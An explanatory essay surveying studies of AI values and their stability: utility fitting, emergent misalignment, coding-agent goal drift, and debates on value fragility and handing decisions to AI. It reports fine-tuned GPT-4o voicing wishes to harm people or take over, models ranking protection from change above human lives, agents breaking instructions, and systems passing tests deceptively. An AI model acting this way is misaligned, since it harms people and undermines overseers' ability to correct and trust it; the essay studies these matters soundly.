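In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to measure how often the model chose each outcome. A "preference" here is only a pattern in these choices.

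They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would explain all of a model's choices at once. Outcome A has an average utility $m_A$ and some random variation, with standard deviation $s_A$, and outcome B has $m_B$ and $s_B$. The model should then choose A over B with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

As before, $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. If two outcomes have averages of 1.0 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 80 percent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and standard deviations that best fit the choices. If even these fit badly, the choices probably don't come from a single ranking.

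The utilities fitted better in models that were more capable, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Circular preferences, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, also became rarer. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had chosen at random.

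More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers pretrain their models on much the same text, a simpler explanation than the rationalist one that better reasoners converge. A moral philosopher would not defend all of these utilities. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

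One result resembles Omohundro's prediction that capable agents protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare various outcomes with futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models showed a greater tendency to rate a future lower when it reversed a stronger preference. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that any current model would actively resist retraining. Larger models also tended to give lower ratings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. Models' moderate preference for other kinds of power did not change with capability.

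### How far the answers depend on the question

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. If the utilities reflect real values, they should also predict how a model's choices change when an outcome gets a little better or worse. For example, if a model prefers some outcome to a country letting its citizens criticise the government in print, it should also prefer that outcome to a country allowing criticism only in private.

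To test this, Ajayi and colleagues took 100 statements from Mazeika's list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it chose each stronger version at least as often as every weaker one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each of six models passed, with and without time to reason before answering.

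| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of its family) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of its family) | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The average across the 16 set-ups that Ajayi and colleagues tested was 59.5 percent. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they agreed with the intended order 97 percent of the time, so they could tell which version was better. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning time helped five of the six models in the table, the smallest most of all.

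A single small dip across the seven versions is enough to fail this test, and most of the failing curves still rose overall. But a model that gives the same answer to all seven versions passes, and Claude Opus 4.6 often did something close to this. With reasoning, its choices clearly followed the strength of the statement in only 58 percent of comparisons, compared with 86 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which has the lowest score in the table. Giving the same answer throughout can be sensible, since a slightly freer press need not outweigh a cure for a disease. Still, the table's percentages are a poor way to rank models by how coherent their values are.

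A model's preferences also depend somewhat on the task it is doing. Trhlik and colleagues gave five models choices like Mazeika's between 50 outcomes, either with no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of .96 between rankings. But 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks, and the implied exchange rates were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was about two and a half times the lowest.

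Some of these shifts affected the choices that matter most for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other settings. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity may rise with capability, which would complicate Mazeika's view that values become firmer as models improve.

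Small changes of wording had less effect. When Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries in a related experiment, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question made one in 10 percent. About 5 percent would look significant by chance. Wording may matter more for moral questions. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking the same question in several ways reveals inconsistencies that don't show up with a single phrasing.

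Mazeika's method treats such inconsistencies as random noise around one underlying ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this assumption. If a model chooses A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, then with one ranking and equal noise it should choose A over C at least 70 percent of the time. Every model tested broke this rule too often for equal noise to explain. Mazeika's formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so a single ranking with uneven noise might still explain some of the violations.

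By Schwartz's definition, a value applies across situations. The models' broad priorities, such as saving a life over receiving money, seem to meet that condition, but their exchange rates don't. The exchange rates may shift because a model's predictions of what the user expects change, even if its values stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these predictions from the model's preferences.

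### Do newer models behave better?

Choices on a questionnaire are only a rough guide to how a model behaves. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven more recent models. The utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices held out for testing, and did almost as well for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as for the others. But these preferences did not influence the models' behaviour as incentives should.

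Developers report their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. Anthropic tested this only in its own models, using a narrow set of questions about their welfare.

If a developer's own tests found that its newest model exceeded its authority more often than the previous one, the new model wouldn't necessarily have worse values. A more capable system can find ways around a restriction that a weaker one would miss, so the same disposition may lead to more violations. Similarly, a selfish player of the repeated prisoner's dilemma would start cheating once he was clever enough to avoid detection. To test whether values or capability explained the increase, the developer could put both models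 in situations where they demonstrably know how to exceed their authority, and compare how often each does so.

### Erratic mistakes and consistent ones

If a capable system does something its developers didn't intend, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just be acting erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. They gave the model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

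$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. The four invented models below each answer a question four times, and the right answer is 10.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
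|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 9, 12, 9, 12 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 90% |

The model in the last row is more accurate than the one above it, and its answers scatter less. Its incoherence is still higher because its bias is so much smaller. So an increase in incoherence doesn't mean a model has become more erratic overall.

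Hägele and colleagues tested several models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. On questions where models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of their errors. The researchers also compared models of different sizes from one family, Qwen3. The larger models made fewer errors. Their errors on easy questions were also more consistent, while on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

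In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at staying on course. From their experiments, the researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

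This conclusion goes further than the experiments, because most of them measured bias as distance from a correct answer that training had also rewarded. A model with a bad goal might still answer chemistry questions correctly. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that if there were such a mismatch, which is the danger the evolution analogy points to, consistent errors would dominate as models improved and other errors shrank.

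Behavior can also vary while values stay the same. In the experiments by Proto and colleagues, less intelligent players often ruined a profitable partnership by mistake, though they seem to have wanted the same thing as the other players. A model that fixes a program on one attempt and breaks it on the next may likewise have the same goal both times. Mazeika found that preferences become more consistent as models become more capable, while Hägele found that errors on hard tasks may not. Both findings could therefore be right.

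### Narrow training, broad changes

Further training can change a model's apparent values. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. Afterward, its answers to questions on unrelated subjects sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it. The training should not have made GPT-4o more intelligent, so greater capability can't explain the change.

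Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depended on the questions. About 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the results were interesting, compared with only 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 openly available models, giving them 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One began with the speaker saying what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun. A separate model scored how well aligned each completion was, from 0 to 10.

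GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 other models, only two very large ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs, and three did so in one. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the effect was .67. With so few models, the 95 percent range runs from about .2 to .9, so larger models are probably more susceptible, but it is unclear by how much. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment.

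Misalignment appeared late in training. When the models last gave normal answers, they had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average, so a developer who stopped training there could have avoided most of the harm. This also suggests that the models learned the narrow skill partly separately from the broader bad conduct.

A likely explanation is that pretraining had already taught these models how villains talk. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that corresponded to a toxic character and was linked to the misaligned answers. They also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts rather than from examples. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*,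 found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and adjusting such patterns in misaligned models brought their answers nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web pages for text connected with these patterns and found many stories about villains and domination.

If this is right, training on insecure code brought out a character the model could already play more than it gave the model new values. The result still looks like value drift when compared with the model's earlier answers. The assistant would have rejected the villain's aims, and no argument persuaded it to adopt them. A model's state before training also seems to affect how far it changes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before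 narrow training to partly predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Emergent misalignment may be a shallow change. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. After the researchers adjusted the training data without altering its meaning, the models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The researchers suspect that earlier experiments overestimated how robust emergent misalignment is, and that some of it reflects superficial features of the data or the tests.

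Developers can also use further training to change a model's preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, with profiles based on the American census, and trained a model to choose as the assembly would. The model's political bias fell, even on questions the training had not covered. Further training may also make preferences more orderly. In the test by Ajayi and colleagues, a version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining passed 10 percent of comparisons, while the finished model passed 71 to 80 percent. But they calculated the pretrained version's choices from its internal probabilities, which can reveal dips too small to show up in 20 repeated answers.

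### Drift during a long task

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs for many steps without help. Its instructions may prioritize one thing while other text it encounters supports another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested three such agents in this situation in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (March 2026). Each run consisted of 12 programming requests, and the researchers repeated every version of the experiment ten times. In some versions, they added comments to the code to persuade the agent to break its instructions. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about legal penalties.

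| The instructions favoured | The comments favoured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (keep users' personal details in the data) | Privacy | GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the instructions |
| Convenience (write passwords into the code) | Security | The same two broke them more often as the run went on |
| Efficiency (skip a repeated identity check) | Security | GPT-5 mini broke them in every run by the ninth request; the others rarely did |
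| Privacy | Usefulness | Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke them; the others almost never did |
| Security | Convenience or efficiency | Little change |

With only ten runs, an observed rate of 100 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 70 percent. But GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 showed a clear asymmetry, in that they mostly stopped following instructions that conflicted with privacy or security and kept following those that protected them.

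Saebo and colleagues call this goal drift because the agents moved away from their instructed goal, but an instruction in a file is not a lasting standard of the agent's own. If privacy and security are closer to what training instilled, these two agents' values persisted and overrode the instructions. The agents may have had a fair reason to change course. An employee who found a note from the legal department forbidding what her manager had requested might also stop, though she would probably check with the manager first.

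Some violations were probably mistakes. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly failed to write the passwords into the code even when no comments argued against it, but a second model checking for deliberate violations found none in these cases. Results from Hägele and colleagues also suggest that long tasks produce more erratic behaviour. When the same model attempted the same programming problem many times, the attempts with more steps than usual had more incoherent errors, though they were about as successful on average.

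In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) studied drift over a series of conversations. They had three language models play about 1,200 characters based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each character had a position on two scales associated with Inglehart, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Each character had about six conversations with partners from other cultures, on subjects such as retirement ages and the cost of university. After every conversation, the model added a summary to the character's memory.

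A separate model judged which values each character expressed. The table gives the percentage of characters who expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations, and the percentage whose values over the whole series differed from those in the first two.

| Model | Showed assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6 | 3.9 |
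| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1 | 6.4 |

The drift rates probably understate how much the characters changed. The judgment of the whole series included the first two conversations, about a third of the total, so a change near the end would have to outweigh them to register. The rates also don't measure whether a character kept the values it was given, because most characters had not shown those values to begin with.

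When the researchers gave the models only the assigned values, without details such as age, religion and occupation, GPT-4o showed those values at the start in 71 percent of cases, though this test used only 82 characters. The details may have called up stereotypes that conflicted with the assigned values. The models also tended to produce characters who were both traditional and focused on survival. Such characters were meant to make up 10 percent of the total, but by the end they made up 18 percent of GPT-4o's characters and nearly 40 percent of those that Gemini and Gemma played.

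## How far the human cases carry over to advanced AI

Nobody has measured what happens to an AI system's values as it becomes far more capable than people, so some writers reason from the human record instead. An optimist could argue like this:

1. Human values mostly survive gains in intelligence.
2. They survive because of something general about minds that learn.
3. Advanced AI systems will be minds that learn in the same general way.
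4. The values of AI systems will therefore tend to survive gains in intelligence too.

In 2022 the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people are the best evidence we have about how to align an intelligent mind. People have general intelligence, and many of them sincerely care about others, so some process during their lives must produce that care. A woman presumably starts life with fairly crude rewards, such as pleasure in warmth and company, yet she ends up loving a particular child. Turner and Pope want researchers to work out how this happens, because the same principles might apply to machines.

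They don't claim that values survive a gain in intelligence by default, so the optimist needs more than they provide. A defender of their view compared human kindness to bird flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that carry far more. The same defender was encouraged by how much people differ in kindness. If you started with 1,024 people and repeatedly kept the kinder half, you would reach the kindest person in only ten rounds ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). The defender reasoned that if so little selection makes so much difference, much greater kindness should be possible. But ten rounds of keeping the taller half would find someone more than 20 centimetres above average height, and that doesn't suggest people could grow to ten metres.

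Stuart Armstrong, who has defended the orthogonality thesis, objected that human values aren't especially stable. In his view, people are limited, and they call whatever stays the same within those limits their values. For example, people before modern contraception seemed to value both having children and enjoying sex. Many later kept enjoying sex without having children, and decided that this was what they had really valued all along. Armstrong thinks a survey before contraception would have produced mixed answers. He accepts that people preserve something of their earlier values as they adjust them, but doubts that the human way of doing this would work up to superintelligence.

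Turner replied with a thought experiment in which someone has a range of pills that would change her values in any way she liked, and she understands what each pill would do. She probably wouldn't choose one that left her new values almost completely at odds with her old ones. But people seldom get to choose like this. For example, the Canadian pupils who became less religious because of an extra year of school didn't know it would have that effect.

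Armstrong's objection is strongest against stories people tell in hindsight. It is weaker against studies that asked people the same questions twice, such as the one of gifted teenagers, though the correlations in that study were low enough to support only a modest claim about how well values survive.

### What else may keep human values steady

No study has followed an adult with settled values who became several times better at reasoning, which is the case that matters most for the optimist. Children gain the most ability, but they do so before their values have settled, and the drugs tested on healthy adults barely improve their thinking.

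Even if human values did survive such a gain, the reason might be the kind of brain people inherit rather than anything general about learning. The two patients with ventromedial damage from infancy had normal intelligence but grew up to steal and lie, so learning seems to produce concern for others only when certain brain structures are intact. An AI system doesn't inherit those structures, though developers may be able to provide something that serves the same function.

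People also spend many years depending on others who are stronger and know more. Parents correct a child thousands of times before she can do much damage, and AI developers often correct their systems far more times than any parent could. However, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI training relies at every stage on human judgements, which are biased, sensitive to context and limited by what the judges know. A mother can usually tell whether her six-year-old is lying about a broken vase, but a developer may not be able to tell whether a model's proof is sound, so he may reward one that only looks convincing. Voudouris and colleagues add that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. An accountant who stops caring about honesty, for example, still risks being caught by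 auditors, losing her reputation and going to prison.

Human values also have little time to change before people die. In Kelly's study of engaged couples, the correlation for religious values over twenty years was about .79 after correction for measurement error. If the same rate of change continued for a century, the correlation would fall to $.79^5$, or about .3. For concern about other people, it would fall from .45 to $.45^5$, or about .02, so you could predict almost nothing about how much someone cared about others at the end from how much they cared at the start. If change depends on how much a mind learns rather than how many years pass, an AI system might go through a century's worth of change in months.

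This calculation probably overstates the danger because some influences on a person never change, which should keep the correlation from falling so far. An AI system might also change more slowly than a person for the same amount of learning, or not at all if its developers stop updating it. But human stability over one lifetime isn't good evidence of stability over a much longer course of learning.

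Developers can also copy an AI system, retrain it or restore an earlier version, and these abilities could help or hurt. If a new version of a model behaves worse than the last one, developers can compare the two and go back, which doctors can't do for a person with bvFTD. But copying removes a protection that human societies have. When one person stops caring about strangers, another may start, so the average can stay the same. If a million copies of a model receive the same bad update, they all change together. Retraining can also have unintended effects. For example, training GPT-4o to write insecure code made some of its answers on other subjects malicious.

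If Omohundro is right that capable agents protect their goals, an AI system that could alter itself might protect its own much better than any person can. Its values would then survive increases in intelligence, as optimists hope, but for a reason that has little to do with people, and bad values would survive as reliably as good ones.

### What wealth and power do to people

A gain in intelligence rarely gives a person much power. A brilliant mathematician still has to pay her rent and obey the law. An AI system could gain intelligence and power together, in which case studies of people whose intelligence changed would show little about how the added power affected its values.

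Winning the lottery gives people wealth, one kind of power, without making them more intelligent. In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald compared British winners' political attitudes before and after their wins. Winners tended to switch towards supporting a right-wing party and become less egalitarian, and the effect grew with the size of the win. The prizes ran up to £200,000, according to The Conversation's *Lottery wins make people more likely to vote Conservative*.

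In *Pocketbook Politics*, Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues compared people who won large prizes in four Swedish lotteries with otherwise similar players who won little or nothing. Their survey of political and moral attitudes had 3,362 respondents, whose prizes averaged about $82,000. Winners of large prizes became more hostile to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. Their other political views may have moved slightly to the right, but not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers found no evidence that the money changed winners' moral values.

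These studies suggest that people can change their politics without changing what they care about. A man who always put his children first has a new reason to oppose inheritance tax once he has something to leave them. It is harder to explain this way why the British winners became less egalitarian, unless they had favoured equality mainly because they expected to gain from it. In *Money makes people right-wing and inegalitarian*, Oswald and Powdthavee contrast two possible sources of political attitudes, deeply moral views and self-interest. If self-interest explains much of what looks like principle, then an AI system that defends fairness while it is weak might stop once it no longer needs fair treatment from anyone.

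Wealth doesn't seem to make people more law-abiding, either. Richer people have fewer criminal convictions, but *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, found that winning the lottery did not clearly change a player's risk of conviction. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect even one-fifth as large as the difference between rich and poor would suggest.

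An $82,000 lottery prize doesn't let the winner ignore the police, so studies of lottery winners can't show what great power does to people. Experiments in which people only feel powerful are even less informative, and some have failed to replicate. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that, in an experiment with 42 people, briefly holding expansive, dominant postures made participants more willing to take risks and changed their hormone levels. When Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people, the postures made participants feel more powerful but had no detectable effect on their risk-taking or hormones.

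One participant in the discussion of Turner and Pope's essay gave a reason to think human goodwill depends partly on weakness. A healthy woman may support a system that looks after the sick because she could fall ill herself. If supporting it costs her £1,000 and it would be worth £30,000 to her if she fell ill, she gains on average when her chance of illness is above one in thirty. People in her position may agree on a more general rule that everyone deserves equal treatment, and come to believe in it. An AI system with secure copies of itself in several countries would have much less reason to join such an agreement.

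Defenders of Turner and Pope answered that parents love babies who are completely in their power, and that some people give up meat for the sake of animals that will never repay them. These examples show that an intelligent mind can care about the weak. But the critic also described someone who had held total power all his life and learned that he could settle any dispute by destroying his opponents. One of the defenders agreed that such a person probably wouldn't care much about other people.

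### When surviving values are slightly wrong

A pessimist can accept that an AI system's values would survive and still expect a disaster:

1. After training, an AI system's values will differ at least slightly from what people would want.
2. Those values will survive as the system becomes more capable.
3. A capable enough system will be able to reshape the world to suit its values.
4. The best possible world according to slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless to people.
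5. Such a system would therefore create a world that is nearly worthless to people.

Yudkowsky has long argued for the fourth step, which he calls the fragility of value. If a mind shared all our values but never got bored, it might fill the future with one wonderful experience, repeated forever. If instead it didn't care about contact with reality, it might put everyone in machines that simulate happy lives.

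Values that are only slightly wrong don't always lead to bad outcomes, however. Suppose that an AI system's ranking of possible worlds, $A$, correlates at $r$ with our own ranking, $B$, and that both follow bell curves. If the system chooses a world that scores $a$ standard deviations above average by its own values, we should expect that world's score by our values to be

$$E[B \mid A = a] = r\,a$$

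The best of a million random worlds would score about 4.9 standard deviations above average on the system's values. If the system's scores and ours correlate at $r = .9$, that world would score about 4.4 on our values, nearly as good as if we had chosen. A pessimist has to argue that this correlation no longer holds among extreme worlds that a weaker mind could never create. If it fell to zero there, the world the system ranks highest would be no better for us than a random one.

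The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether the same argument would apply to people. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track for several stations and then split towards opposite ends of the map. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would pay for anaesthetics in a poor hospital. But if they could remake the universe, a classical utilitarian might fill it with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might leave it empty.

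Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as spending eternity in a machine that provides perfect experiences. If they still felt that way after careful thought, by Yudkowsky's argument they would be about as dangerous to him as an AI that only maximizes paperclips. One could reply that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Human evidence gives it little support, because the most intelligent people differ in their values almost as much as everyone else does.

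Soares expects AI systems to have a tangle of conflicting drives, and thinks that what they end up wanting will depend on the details of how they resolve them. Carlsmith points out that this describes people too. Yudkowsky explains the danger by arguing that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its goals. A woman who wrongly thinks a bridge is safe will learn of her mistake if it collapses under her, but nothing comparable happens if she decides that only her own pleasure matters. She could keep reflecting and become more consistent without becoming kinder.

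Carlsmith then takes the argument to its extreme. If the smallest difference in values ruins the future, you shouldn't trust anyone but yourself with great power. You shouldn't even trust yourself next week, because reading a book or falling in love might have changed your values by then. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would do far better with the universe than an AI that only wants to make paperclips. He uses it to show that anyone who relies on the fragility of value needs to explain why it applies to AI systems but not to people, or else worry about people as well. In a later essay, he gives a partial explanation, which is that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

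For Carlsmith, the comparison also makes alignment look more like a problem about the balance of power than about values. People's values have always differed, and they live together partly because laws, elections and rivals keep anyone from having total control. If that is right, we can learn little from human history about the extremes of power that worry pessimists, because nobody has ever reached them.

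Even if power were divided among many AI systems, people could still end up badly off if none of those systems cared about them. One of Carlsmith's readers accepted this but rejected a stronger claim, that every additional powerful being with different values makes us worse off. If that claim were true, each of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, since we would have a larger share of power. That seems wrong, because other people also trade with us, invent things and keep us company.

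### How human an AI system's motives need to be

In the later essay, which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that people need AI systems that follow instructions safely, not systems whose values they would trust to run the universe. In his view, such a system's idea of an ideal future matters less than whether it refuses to take certain actions, such as deceiving its operators, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

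He thinks that refusals can tolerate more error than goals can. Bob and Sally might both be honest but disagree about a few strange cases, such as whether a magician lies to his audience. If you trust Sally to report a theft at work, you can probably trust Bob too. An AI system's concept of honesty might differ from ours in a similar way, and the system might still refuse to lie whenever it matters. A program can also recognise cats well enough to be useful even if the picture it would rate as the most cat-like possible would look bizarre to us.

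This works only if the system treats honesty as a limit on what it does, not as an outcome to maximise. An agent that wanted to minimise the number of lies in the world might tell one now to prevent five later. An agent with a rule against lying would refuse, even if refusing meant it would lie five times in future.

Carlsmith's approach also changes which human evidence matters most. After a large gain in intelligence, whether a person would still refuse to do what she now considers unthinkable matters more than whether she would still rank knowledge above money. Some refusals seem robust. Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rejected harming others for personal gain as often as healthy people did, though only in imagined cases. But an AI system that was only as honest as ordinary people would be unsafe. In the experiment with dice, people who took a placebo lied about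 roughly a fifth of their losing rolls when nobody could catch them.

A clever system might also do harm without breaking any of its rules. If it won't lie, it could mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Stronger rules don't necessarily solve it, and a system that is too cautious about breaking them may be useless. Carlsmith expects these problems to be more manageable when people also limit what the system can do, so that taking over would be difficult and risky. A slight wish for more power would then not be enough to make it try.

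Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about what happens when a system becomes much more intelligent and faces situations unlike any in its training. Carlsmith replies that developers could try to separate the two changes by making the system more capable only where it had no opportunity to do serious harm, testing it thoroughly at its new level, and only then giving it more freedom. Similarly, a hospital can watch a newly trained surgeon operate before letting her work alone. The approach wouldn't help if the system understood the tests and behaved well only to pass them, which Carlsmith considers a serious danger.

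He is optimistic partly because the models of 2025 followed instructions well in situations their training hadn't covered. He hopes that somewhat more capable systems will be about as reliable, and that people can use them to work out how to make the next ones safe. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are more intelligent than people and whose motives nobody understands.

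### Should an AI system keep its values?

If slaveholders in 1800 had built machines that permanently held their values, those machines might still be hunting runaway slaves. Developers who permanently fix today's values in an AI system could be making a similar mistake, because people alive now are probably wrong about something important too.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments. Under this proposal, people would eventually let such systems make most high-stakes decisions. The essay suggests that nearly every society in history has oppressed somebody without seeing much wrong with it, and that ours is probably no exception. Possible examples from our own society include our neglect of wild animal suffering and our future treatment of conscious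 machines, if there are any.

Some unresolved moral questions could make an enormous difference. Totalists about population judge a world by adding up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a certain level. The table compares two invented worlds, with the critical level set at 5.

| | Crowded world | Smaller world |
|---|---|---|
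| People | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Welfare of each person | 2 | 10 |
| Value according to totalism (billions) | 200 | 100 |
| Value according to the critical-level theory (billions) | −300 | 50 |

A totalist would choose the crowded world, which a critical-level theorist would consider worse than no world. An AI system with stable values could therefore do terrible harm if it permanently adopted the wrong theory.

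Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to meet several conditions before people hand over decisions to them. There should be strong evidence that they aren't scheming. They should be good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge, and should have succeeded at less important work, such as running a company. Their preferences should be stable, changing only for good reasons, and they should not want to make their present values permanent. If there are objective moral truths, the AIs would follow them. If there aren't, they would act like a parliament in which each moral theory held seats in proportion to how many people would support it after careful thought. For example, totalists might have half the seats and critical-level theorists a fifth.

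Because people might dislike what the AI systems decide, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and the systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that values will change over long periods anyway unless somebody locks them in, so the choice is between change guided by good arguments and change toward whatever values happen to spread.

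However, it is hard to tell good arguments from persuasive ones. Bentham's Bulldog says that we could learn whether an AI system had found a moral truth by asking it, once we were confident that it was good at philosophy. But philosophers disagree with each other about population ethics, and they can only judge arguments that they can follow. Debunking arguments might also lead a system to abandon good values, as Dale and Saad fear.

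There is also a conflict with Carlsmith's proposal. If a system would drop its refusal to seize power whenever it met a good enough moral argument, its safety depends on which arguments it meets. One way to reduce the conflict is to let the system change its mind about whose welfare matters and tell people so, while its refusal to deceive or overpower them stays fixed. People would then decide whether to act on what it told them.

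Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if a superintelligent AI told people that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, most of them probably wouldn't care. That may be right about wild animals, but adults sometimes change their minds about moral questions quickly, as many Americans did about same-sex marriage.
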